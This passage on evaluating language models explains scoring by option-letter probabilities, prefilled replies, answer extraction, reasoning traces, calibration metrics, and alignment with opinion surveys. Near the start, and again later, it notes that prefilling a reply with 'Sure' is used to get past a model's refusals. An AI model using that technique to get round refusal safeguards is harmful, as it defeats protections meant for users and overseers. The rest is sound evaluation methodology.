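An evaluator can avoid these openings with output prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. Guo and colleagues did this for their forecasts. The evaluator places a phrase such as "my answer is:" after the marker that opens the model's turn, then reads the letter probabilities at the next position. The model processes the phrase as though it had already written it. People also use prefilling to get around refusals, by starting the reply to a forbidden request with "Sure".

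Cappelletti and colleagues tested it on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 tests, using the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They compared it with a plain prompt and with a prompt that also told the model to answer only with one of the options. These results show both where it helped and where it didn't:

| Model and test | Plain | With instruction | Prefilled |
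|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 62.1% | 57.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 90.2% | 78.7% | 94.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, OpenBookQA | 73.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 7B, Moral Stories | 77.5% | 65.7% | 64.3% |

With the plain prompt, Gemma 2 9B always began its answer with "The", as in "The correct answer is". The instruction alone gave it most of the possible gain on MMLU. Instructions were less dependable elsewhere, and on ARC-Easy they lowered the scores of six of the eight models by 11 to 30 points. Prefilling raised every model's average over the 14 tests by 1.8 to 25.9 points.

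Cappelletti and colleagues also checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. On MMLU, prefilling raised this share from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0% to 99.2% for Gemma 2 9B. For the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, although the model's accuracy under letter scoring was 79.7%. On Social IQa, a test about social situations, prefilling lowered the share for Ministral 8B from 94.3% to 71.5%. The prefilled phrase ended in a space, which may have made the usual letter token less likely in some models. Evaluators should therefore check the most probable token after prefilling too.

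The team checked whether "A" was being used as an article by counting the different tokens that came second in replies beginning with a valid letter. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the figures work out to roughly 40 different tokens with the plain prompt and 5 with prefilling. With prefilling, the letter was therefore less often the first word of an ordinary sentence.

Gemma 7B's score on Moral Stories fell by 13 points with the standard prefilled phrase and by an average of 7 points across ten phrases. Prefilling also scored noticeably lower than freely written answers on MathQA and ARC-Challenge, which Cappelletti and colleagues attribute to questions that require reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, the setup may also be responsible, because Llama 3.1 8B scored only 60.2% even with prefilling, while Gu and colleagues got 79.3% from the older Llama 3 8B with letters and five solved examples.

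Prefilling also makes it hard for a model to refuse. That helps researchers measure knowledge, but they need to count refusals when they study how models respond to users.

### Close agreement in a 2026 study

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found almost no mismatch when they compared the two in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a study of how readily models change an answer when a user suggests another one. They read the letter logits of 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then let each model continue writing. The written letter matched the top-ranked one in at least 98.5% of cases for every model, prompt format and test, except for two base models. Mistral wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases on tests with four options, and Qwen2.5 had the same problem on one test.

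Some of this agreement follows from the method. The models always wrote their most probable token, so any reply that opened with a letter had to open with the top-ranked one. A mismatch could occur only if the reply opened with something else or later gave a different answer. Yao and colleagues found that, when there was no follow-up message, at most 0.2% of replies gave a letter and then reasons against it.

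The prompt made the reply unlikely to open with anything but a letter. It included the instruction "Answer with a single letter only", and for chat models the team began the reply with "Answer:". Wang and colleagues also ended their prompts with "Answer:", but they put it in the user's message, so the model still had to open its own reply. Llama 2 7B had a 51% mismatch on MMLU even though they instructed it to give only a single letter.

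Yao and colleagues also used newer models and factual questions, which lead to fewer refusals than opinion questions. Newer models alone can't explain the agreement, because their study included the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and when Cappelletti and colleagues tested that model with a plain prompt, a letter was its most probable token on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. The most likely explanation is the combination of a strict instruction and prefilling, though the studies differ in too many ways to measure the effect of each.

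Marcuzzo and colleagues also used a strict prompt, which demanded only the option's label and gave an example, and they got similar results from both methods on fables. On 100 questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by its first written token and 71.0% by letter probabilities, while GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. The comparison used only the first written token, so it could not detect a model that changed its answer later in the reply.

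### Mistakes in extracting the written answer

A written reply has to be turned into a letter before anyone can score it, and this step introduces errors too. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 replies to MMLU questions from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the readers' answers with letter scoring, a search for patterns such as "Answer: C", and xFinder, a pair of models finetuned to extract answers. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that occur by chance:

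```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

These are the values multiplied by 100:

| Method | No format rule | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 74.7 | | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern search | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

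If chance agreement is 25%, letter scoring's agreement score of 74.7 means that it matched the readers on about 81% of replies. Yet average accuracy without a format rule was nearly the same whether scored by letter (58.3%) or by xFinder (59.7%), so the averages again did not show many of the differences on individual questions.

All the automatic methods agreed less with people when the models reasoned before answering. The human readers could label a reply as having no valid answer, for example if its reasoning supported one option but its conclusion named another. xFinder was trained to recognise invalid answers, but usually chose an option for these replies. Molfese and colleagues built a test of 1,000 replies with contradictory conclusions, and the larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of them, and 10.9% of another 1,000 replies that argued for several answers.

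An extractor may also answer the question itself. When the team gave the larger xFinder model MMLU replies that chose no option, it still picked one in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the wording. About 70% of its picks were the correct answer, so it could give a model credit for answers the model never gave. General-purpose extractors can be worse. On replies that Khatun and Brown checked by hand, their own script extracted the answer correctly 95% of the time and ChatGPT only 66%.

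A strict answer format makes extraction easier but can lower accuracy. With xFinder extracting the answers, accuracy on MMLU's science and mathematics questions was 47.2% when the models reasoned first and 43.6% when they had to use a fixed format. On humanities questions, it was 55.0% in both cases.

The largest errors come from scoring replies by their first character when they begin with reasoning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that, with ordinary prompts, this method gave five models an average accuracy of 79.6% on ARC-Challenge. When the prompt asked for reasoning, it gave 14.2%, because it took the first letter of words such as "Let" or "The" as the answer. A pattern search on the same replies gave 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" after the reasoning and having the model produce one letter gave 80.8%.

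### Models that reason before they answer

A letter read after the reasoning depends on which text the model happened to write. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the probability of an answer y to a question x as a sum over every reasoning text z that the model could write:

```
p(y | x) = sum over z of p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)
```

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes the text z, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer after that text. The sum has the same form as the earlier calculation with "Sure", but there are far too many possible texts to add up. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling K texts and averaging the letter distributions that follow them:

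```
p(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × [ p(y | x, z_1) + ... + p(y | x, z_K) ]
```

Suppose a model writes ten reasoning texts for the astronomy question. The letter B has a probability of 0.99 after seven of them and 0.02 after the other three, so the estimate is the average, 0.70. An evaluator who sampled only one text would report 0.99 or 0.02. The estimate typically has an error of about 0.14 with ten texts and about 0.05 with 100. The evaluator should sample at the temperature at which the model will be used, because temperature changes how often the model writes each text.

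An evaluator can count the written answers instead, as with replies that contain no reasoning. This also works for models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, for which Marcuzzo and colleagues could not get log-probabilities.

A letter read before any reasoning measures what the model would answer without reasoning. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) compared letter probabilities before and after reasoning in seven models. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 43.7% before reasoning to 67.2% after, while a Qwen3 model's fell from 68.8% to 64.4%.

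To find out what the letter after reasoning depends on, Chen and colleagues inserted one model's reasoning into another model's reply. Given the same set of reasoning texts, every model had almost the same accuracy. The source of the reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in average accuracy, and the model reading it for almost none. They suggest this is because the reasoning often ends with an explicit conclusion. A high letter probability after the reasoning may therefore mean little more than that the model is repeating that conclusion.

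The reading model had more influence on the rest of the distribution. It accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in how far the letter probabilities were from the spread of people's answers. Reasoning usually brought the two closer, even in some cases where accuracy fell.

The team also cut the reasoning off early and read the letters at that point. With half of the reasoning, the text accounted for only 4% of the variation in accuracy on the sentence questions. This rose to 65% with nine-tenths of the reasoning and to 99.5% with all of it. A letter read partway through can therefore depend mostly on the model's own preferences.

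Cutting the reasoning off shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, instead estimate which answer the model would reach if it continued. They keep the first k tokens of a reasoning text, sample many continuations from that point, and count the final answers:

```
p_k(y) = sum over continuations c of p(c | x, first k tokens) × p(y | x, first k tokens, c)
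```

With k = 0 this is the full probability p(y | x). Repeating the procedure at later points shows how the likely answer changes as the model reasons. In one example from Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, 12 is the most probable final answer early on, but 18 later overtakes it. Across 16 models and four tests, they found that the most accurate combinations of model and test had fewer such changes than average. They also distinguish cases where the written answer is right although another answer was more probable, so one correct reply doesn't show that the model would usually be correct.

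To get a single answer, one can sample several reasoning texts and take a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes a gradual version that raises each answer's total probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.84 and 0.16. As the power grows, all the probability moves to the most probable answer, which a majority vote over enough samples would also choose. That answer may win because many different texts lead to it, even if the single most probable text leads to a different one.

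## Letter probabilities as a measure of confidence

Softmax turns any set of logits into probabilities, so a letter probability of 0.8 for B doesn't necessarily mean that B has an 80% chance of being right. A model's confidence is usually the probability of its top letter. The model is calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels of confidence. An evaluator needs many questions with known answers to check this.

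### Measuring calibration and ranking

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

```
ECE = sum over groups of
      (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|
```

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.5:

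| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.09, so confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points on average. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so the ECE alone doesn't show that this model is overconfident. It also doesn't reflect differences within a group. For example, the 45 right answers could be 30 out of 30 on history and 15 out of 30 on law. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. *Mind the Gap* uses ten confidence ranges of equal width, while other studies put an equal number of answers in each group.

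A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% right has an ECE of 0, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) give the opposite example, a model with a confidence of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated.

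The AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, measures this ability to rank answers. Here it is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The model in the table has 65 right and 35 wrong answers, which make 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 900 pairs and ties in 1,075, so the AUC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or 0.63.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model in the table scores 0.226, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

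### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 was poorly calibrated on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues compared its average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. Without solved examples, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With solved examples, the largest difference fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81. These figures may understate the problem, because overconfidence on some questions in a subject can cancel underconfidence on others.

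Some of GPT-3's most confident mistakes would have been correct answers to a slightly different question. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, or 23 pairs.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) got much better results with base models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they tested four models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, TruthfulQA, two reading and logic tests, and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The prompts listed the options with letters in brackets. The largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included solved examples.

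Kadavath and colleagues think it was crucial to list the options in the prompt. Without a list, probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", as Holtzman and colleagues described. A low probability for one wording therefore need not mean low confidence in the answer.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and the probability of D became a much less reliable guide to how often D was right. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help. A model can therefore divide probability well among concrete options but still be poor at judging whether any of them is right.

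OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares one model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each option was right. After post-training, they matched significantly less well. Loss of knowledge probably didn't cause this, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried.

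Open models show the same pattern. In *Mind the Gap*, the base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 1.7 percentage points on MMLU and the chat version had 20.4, although both answered about 58% of questions correctly. The ECE rose from 0.5 to 12.0 for Mistral 7B but only from 0.5 to 3.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the increase varies greatly between developers' models.

### Fourteen chat models on five tests

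Plaut and colleagues studied whether a chat model's probabilities are still useful after its calibration has worsened. They tested 12 open models from the Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, with up to 6,000 from each. Every model answered all 21,407 questions with two wordings of the instruction and no solved examples.

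The team did not simply read the first token. They let each model write a reply, always taking the most probable token, and located the answer in these steps:

1. Search the reply for the first "A.", "B." and so on, since the instruction asked for a letter followed by a full stop.
2. If there is none, search for a letter alone or for the text of an option.
3. Record the probability of the token found, as a share of the full vocabulary.
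4. If both searches fail, count the answer as wrong and set the confidence to zero.

Searching for the full stop helps avoid mistaking the article "A" for option A. Both searches failed on only 0.3% of replies, mostly from weaker models.

Most of the models were clearly overconfident. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated: the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error was −0.21 and not statistically significant. Using the letter distribution would probably have made the overconfidence look worse, because dividing by the total probability of the option letters can only raise each letter's probability.

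The same probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right. These are some of the averages over the five tests and two wordings:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.82 |
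| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.86 |

For the ten most accurate models, the AUC was significantly above 0.5 in 99 of 100 combinations of model, test and wording. For the other four, this was true in only 20 of 40. Accuracy and AUC correlated at 0.83 across the models, and Plaut and colleagues expect AUC to keep improving as models become more capable. However, some models that were almost equally accurate had very different AUCs, such as SOLAR 10.7B at 0.60 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.76.

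The average AUC also varied by test. It was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on the other tests. WinoGrande was not unusually hard to answer, so low accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Plaut and colleagues suggest that its deliberately tricky questions mislead the models.

The raw logit of the answer token, also tested as a measure of confidence, ranked answers less well than the letter probability for most of the open models. For Llama 3 70B, the raw logit had an AUC of 0.73, against 0.82 for the probability. A raw logit depends on the overall level of the logits, which can vary between questions for reasons unrelated to the answer.

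To show a practical use, the team let the models decline to answer when their confidence was below a threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost c points. If p is the true chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when

```
p − c · (1 − p) > 0,   which means   p > c / (1 + c)
```

With a 2-point penalty for wrong answers, a calibrated model should answer when its confidence is above 0.67. An overconfident model would answer too often under this rule, so the threshold has to be set from data. Plaut and colleagues chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers, which worked almost as well as using half of all the questions.

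With the 2-point penalty, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, although it declined 61% of them. GPT-4 Turbo declined about 10% and rose from 60.0 to 65.2. With a 1-point penalty, the strongest models gained almost nothing. Falcon 7B rose from −112.9 to −2.7 under the larger penalty by declining 95% of the questions. Declining all of them would have scored 0, so its rise is not evidence of useful confidence.

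### Why post-training changes the probabilities

Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that B follows in 60% of similar cases and A in the other 40%, and let p be the model's probability for B. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use in post-training, instead rewards the replies that score best. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the two objectives are

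```
pretraining:             average loss = −[0.6 · log p + 0.4 · log(1 − p)]   lowest at p = 0.6
reinforcement learning:  average reward = 0.6 · p + 0.4 · (1 − p)           highest at p = 1
```

The best strategy under the second objective is to write B every time. A model that learns this strategy will give B a probability near 1 but be right only 60% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues give this kind of explanation for their own chat model, writing that reinforcement learning tends to collapse predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward.

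This is probably only part of the explanation. Much of post-training rewards good conversation rather than choosing the correct option letter, so its effect on letter probabilities may be indirect. Developers also use different mixtures of data and methods, which could be why Gemma's calibration worsened so much more than Llama's.

### What temperature scaling can repair

If post-training has mainly made the probabilities too extreme, a higher temperature should help. In temperature scaling, an evaluator uses questions with known answers to choose a single temperature T, usually the one that makes the probabilities best fit those answers, and then divides all later logits by T. An evaluator who has only the letter probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one.

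Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model trained from their base models looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. At that temperature, a letter probability of 0.97, with 0.01 on each of the other three letters, becomes 0.68. That one temperature worked on all three tests suggests that an evaluator may not need a new one for every test. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

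Temperature scaling has several limits even when it works:

- It can't correct a wrong answer. GPT-3's answer of 23 chromosomes would stay, with less confidence behind it.
- It moves all confidence in the same direction. If a model is overconfident in law and underconfident in history, a temperature that improves one makes the other worse.
- It doesn't remove a preference for a letter. A model that favours A may be overconfident when it answers A and underconfident when it answers D.
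- It does little for ranking. With two options, it keeps the order of the questions by confidence exactly as it was.

With more than two options, changing the temperature can somewhat change how questions rank by confidence. For example, the top letter might have a probability of 0.50 on one question, with the rest split evenly among three other letters. On a second question, the top letter might have 0.48 and the next letter 0.47. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.37 and 0.41, so the second question now has the higher confidence, because a higher temperature shifts more probability to three unlikely letters than to one likely letter.

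### Confidence over all tokens, over the letters and in words

Researchers compute ECE from different measures of confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compares two of them, the top letter's probability over the full vocabulary and its probability over the option letters alone.

The audit used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, five tests and five versions of the prompt, giving 125 combinations with 500 questions each. Changing the definition shifted the ECE by an average of 0.149, more than the whole error in the worked example. The shift was over 0.20 in 24% of the combinations.

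The largest change was for Mistral 7B on film reviews, where the expected calibration error fell from 0.891 over all tokens to 0.066 over the letters alone. The top letter was usually the right answer, but its probability over the full vocabulary must have been close to zero because the model was about to write something other than a letter.

Restricting the probabilities to the letters can also make a model look more confident than it is. In the astronomy example, B had a probability of 0.24 over the full vocabulary and 0.83 over the letters alone. The second figure leaves out the 0.71 that was on other tokens, which does no harm if they were the start of "The answer is" but hides doubt if they began replies such as "I'm not sure" or "None of these". The top letter's share also has a minimum, so with two options it is always at least 0.5, even if the model was about to reject both.

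The audit recommends that researchers state which definition they used, and that they preferably use the letters-only version when comparing papers and tests with different numbers of options.

A third kind of confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. After each answer, the audit asked for a probability between 0 and 1. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options:

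| Model | Accuracy | ECE, letters only | ECE, stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, so the models typically gave about 90% confidence to answers that were usually wrong. The letter probabilities were better calibrated for every model, though Gemma's were still poor. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't change the direction of either result. But on the four easier tests, neither kind of confidence was consistently better.

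A model may also fail to state its confidence. With one version of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a usable number for only 0.2% of the film reviews, compared with at least 94% for three other versions. An average over the usable replies can look reasonable even when it covers very few reviews. Letter probabilities don't have this problem, but the most capable commercial models largely don't return them. The audit's results come from small models and may not hold for the commercial ones.

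### The shape of the distribution

ECE and AUC use only the top letter's probability. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, also look at how the rest is divided, with the aim of checking the quality of tests. A good multiple-choice question has wrong options that are tempting, and they reason that a model's probabilities might show which options compete. They describe each question by the top letter's probability and by the normalised residual entropy of the other options:

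```
H = − (sum of q_i · log2 q_i) / log2(number of options − 1)
```

Here q_i is an option's share of the probability left after removing the top letter. H is 1 if the remaining options are equally probable and close to 0 if one of them has nearly all of that probability. In the astronomy example, A, C and D have shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so H is 0.76.

Song and Park ran three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four tests. They plotted each question as a point, using its top probability and H as coordinates, and measured the average distance between points:

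| Test | Accuracy | Average H | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 0.488 | 0.424 |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 0.552 | 0.433 |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 0.536 | 0.479 |

MMLU's questions were the most varied by this measure, and ARC's were the most alike, with top probabilities close to 1 on most of them. The order depends partly on the model. For two of the three larger models that Song and Park tried, HellaSwag's questions were the most varied.

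Overconfidence makes these probabilities harder to interpret. On CommonsenseQA, the average top probability was 0.980 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.945 for Llama 3 8B and 0.988 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while their accuracies were 85.3%, 78.5% and 86.5%. Average confidence was 12 to 16 percentage points above accuracy, and the ECE can't be smaller than that difference. These figures don't support Song and Park's description of Gemma and Qwen as well calibrated. A cluster of top probabilities near 1 may reflect the models' post-training as much as the ease of the questions.

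The division of the remaining probability is even less reliable for single questions. If H measured how well the wrong options compete, different models should roughly agree on which questions have a high H. But the average rank correlation between the three models was only 0.03 on MMLU and 0.18 on CommonsenseQA. Song and Park therefore use H only as an average over a whole test.

To find individual faulty questions, they replaced the wrong options with names of cities, which should make the right answer obvious. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%. They then read the 30 questions that still failed and found that the replacement had caused 21 of the failures. For example, one question asked what is not part of an atom, so every city was a valid answer. The other nine questions had possible faults, including one in which a spreadsheet had turned the fraction 1/6 into "6-Jan". The method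 finds only some faults. On 373 MMLU questions that experts had already checked, it flagged two of the nine that the experts considered flawed.

Song and Park also replaced the right answer with "No Answer", much as Kadavath and colleagues had done with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell from 60.2% to 17.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models usually preferred one of the wrong options. The letter probabilities compare the listed options with one another, so a wrong option can have a high probability even when the model should reject all the concrete answers.

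## Letter probabilities as predictions of survey answers

An opinion survey has no right answers, so an evaluator can't use it to check calibration. Researchers instead compare the model's probability for each option letter with the share of people who chose that option. If 30% of people chose B, a probability of 0.3 on B matches the survey exactly, even if another option was more popular.

### Three meanings of 0.3 on B

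A probability of 0.3 on B could be the model's chance of writing B, its confidence that B is true, or the share of people who would choose B. These can differ, for example, when the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks people whether they think abortion in 2050 will be (A) legal with no restrictions, (B) legal with some restrictions, (C) illegal except in certain cases or (D) illegal with no exceptions.

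Suppose what a model has learned supports a 60% chance that B will come true, and 45% of Americans expect B, more than expect any other option. A chat model trained to give the best single answer may write B every time. The value for B is then 1 if it means the chance that the model writes B, 0.6 if it means confidence that B will come true, and 0.45 if it means the share of people who expect B, so one letter distribution can't give all three. On many opinion questions, confidence that an option is true doesn't apply. If a survey asks how much someone worries about crime, "Worry a little" is neither true nor false in general.

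Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make a similar distinction with a coin that lands on heads more often than tails. A base model completes a sentence about the toss according to how often writers mention heads, while a model that maximises its accuracy should always answer heads. Neither gives the coin's own probability. The base model's answer may differ from it because people often don't mention events in proportion to how often they happen. For example, language models lean towards describing bananas as green, probably because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound method is to have the model state the probabilities in its reply, unless someone trains a separate probability estimator.

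### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used letter scoring to find which Americans a model's answers resemble. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys held between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew's records link each respondent's answers to demographic details, so the team could compute the share of people choosing each option in the whole sample and in 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

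They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with the options in Pew's order. Many questions include "Refused" as a last option. Because it has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all", the team handled it separately. With E as the refusal letter:

```
opinion distribution = P(A), P(B), P(C), P(D), rescaled to sum to one
refusal rate         = P(E) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D) + P(E))
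```

Survey respondents refused to answer 1.5% of the time. Three large OpenAI models tuned on human feedback or demonstrations put 1.8% to 3.8% of their probability on the refusal letter, and the other six put 13% to 21% on it. A model that divided its probability evenly over five letters would put 20% on each, so the higher figures may come from a nearly flat distribution rather than a tendency to refuse. The measure also misses refusals in written replies, and on these surveys a model's written reply often differs from its most probable letter.

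To compare a model with people, Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone answers "A great deal", a model that answers "A fair amount" is one step away, and a model that answers "Not at all" is three steps away. A measure that ignored the order of the options would rate the two as equally wrong. With N options, not counting refusal, the formulas are

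```
distance  = sum over i from 1 to N − 1 of
            |model's total for options 1 to i − people's total for options 1 to i|
alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]
```

An alignment of 1 is a perfect match. Here is an invented question on which most people choose A or B:

| | A | B | C | D | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
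| Model that always answers A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The model that always gives the most popular answer scores lower than an even split, which requires no knowledge of the question.

None of the nine models was as close to the overall US population as even the least typical of the 60 groups. For most models, the alignment with the population was about the same as the alignment between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. These are some of the scores for separate groups:

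| Group | GPT-3 Ada | GPT-3 Davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Base models such as Ada and Davinci gave answers closest to those of people with moderate views and low incomes. The answers of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, were closer to those of liberals and people with high incomes. This model typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model which group to imitate usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but models still matched some groups better than others.

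Ada has the highest score in every row, although it is the smallest of the nine models and did no better than guessing on MMLU. A high alignment score therefore doesn't show that a model has understood the questions.

### Option order and nearly even answers

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue that such scores reveal more about the groups than about the models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, and compared the letter distributions with the answers of about 3.2 million people. People's answers split almost evenly on some questions, such as sex, and very unevenly on others. For example, nearly everyone answers "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months.

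The models' distributions hardly reflected this difference. How even a distribution was depended much more on the model than on the question, and larger models gave more even answers. To see whether a preference for A was responsible, the team asked each question with its options in different orders and measured

```
A-bias = average P(A) over the orders − 1 / (number of options)
```

All the models had a substantial A-bias, strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the options of the question about sex could change GPT-2's simulated population from mostly men to mostly women. When the team relabelled option B as "I", small models favored "I". The team suspects this is because English sentences often begin with "A" and "I".

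Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each option's probability over the different orders in which the options were listed, as evaluators do to remove letter bias on tests. After this adjustment, base models of every size split their probability almost evenly among the options on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

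If a model always gives an even split, its alignment with a group depends only on how evenly that group answers. For example, an even split has an alignment of 0.93 with a group whose answers are divided 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and 0.68 with a group whose answers are divided 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%. In the Pew surveys, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers within their demographic categories. Santurkar and colleagues had found these same groups closest to the base models. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, had the least even answers.

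Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in a random order, and the rankings of models and groups hardly changed. That doesn't answer the objection, because a nearly even distribution matches the same groups best in any order. The objection is less convincing for text-davinci-003, whose distributions were far from even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that letter and order biases may also explain its shift towards liberal and wealthy groups. But if a model with such uneven distributions chose the same content in every order, its answers would be just as concentrated after averaging over the orders, so this explanation has to be tested for each model.

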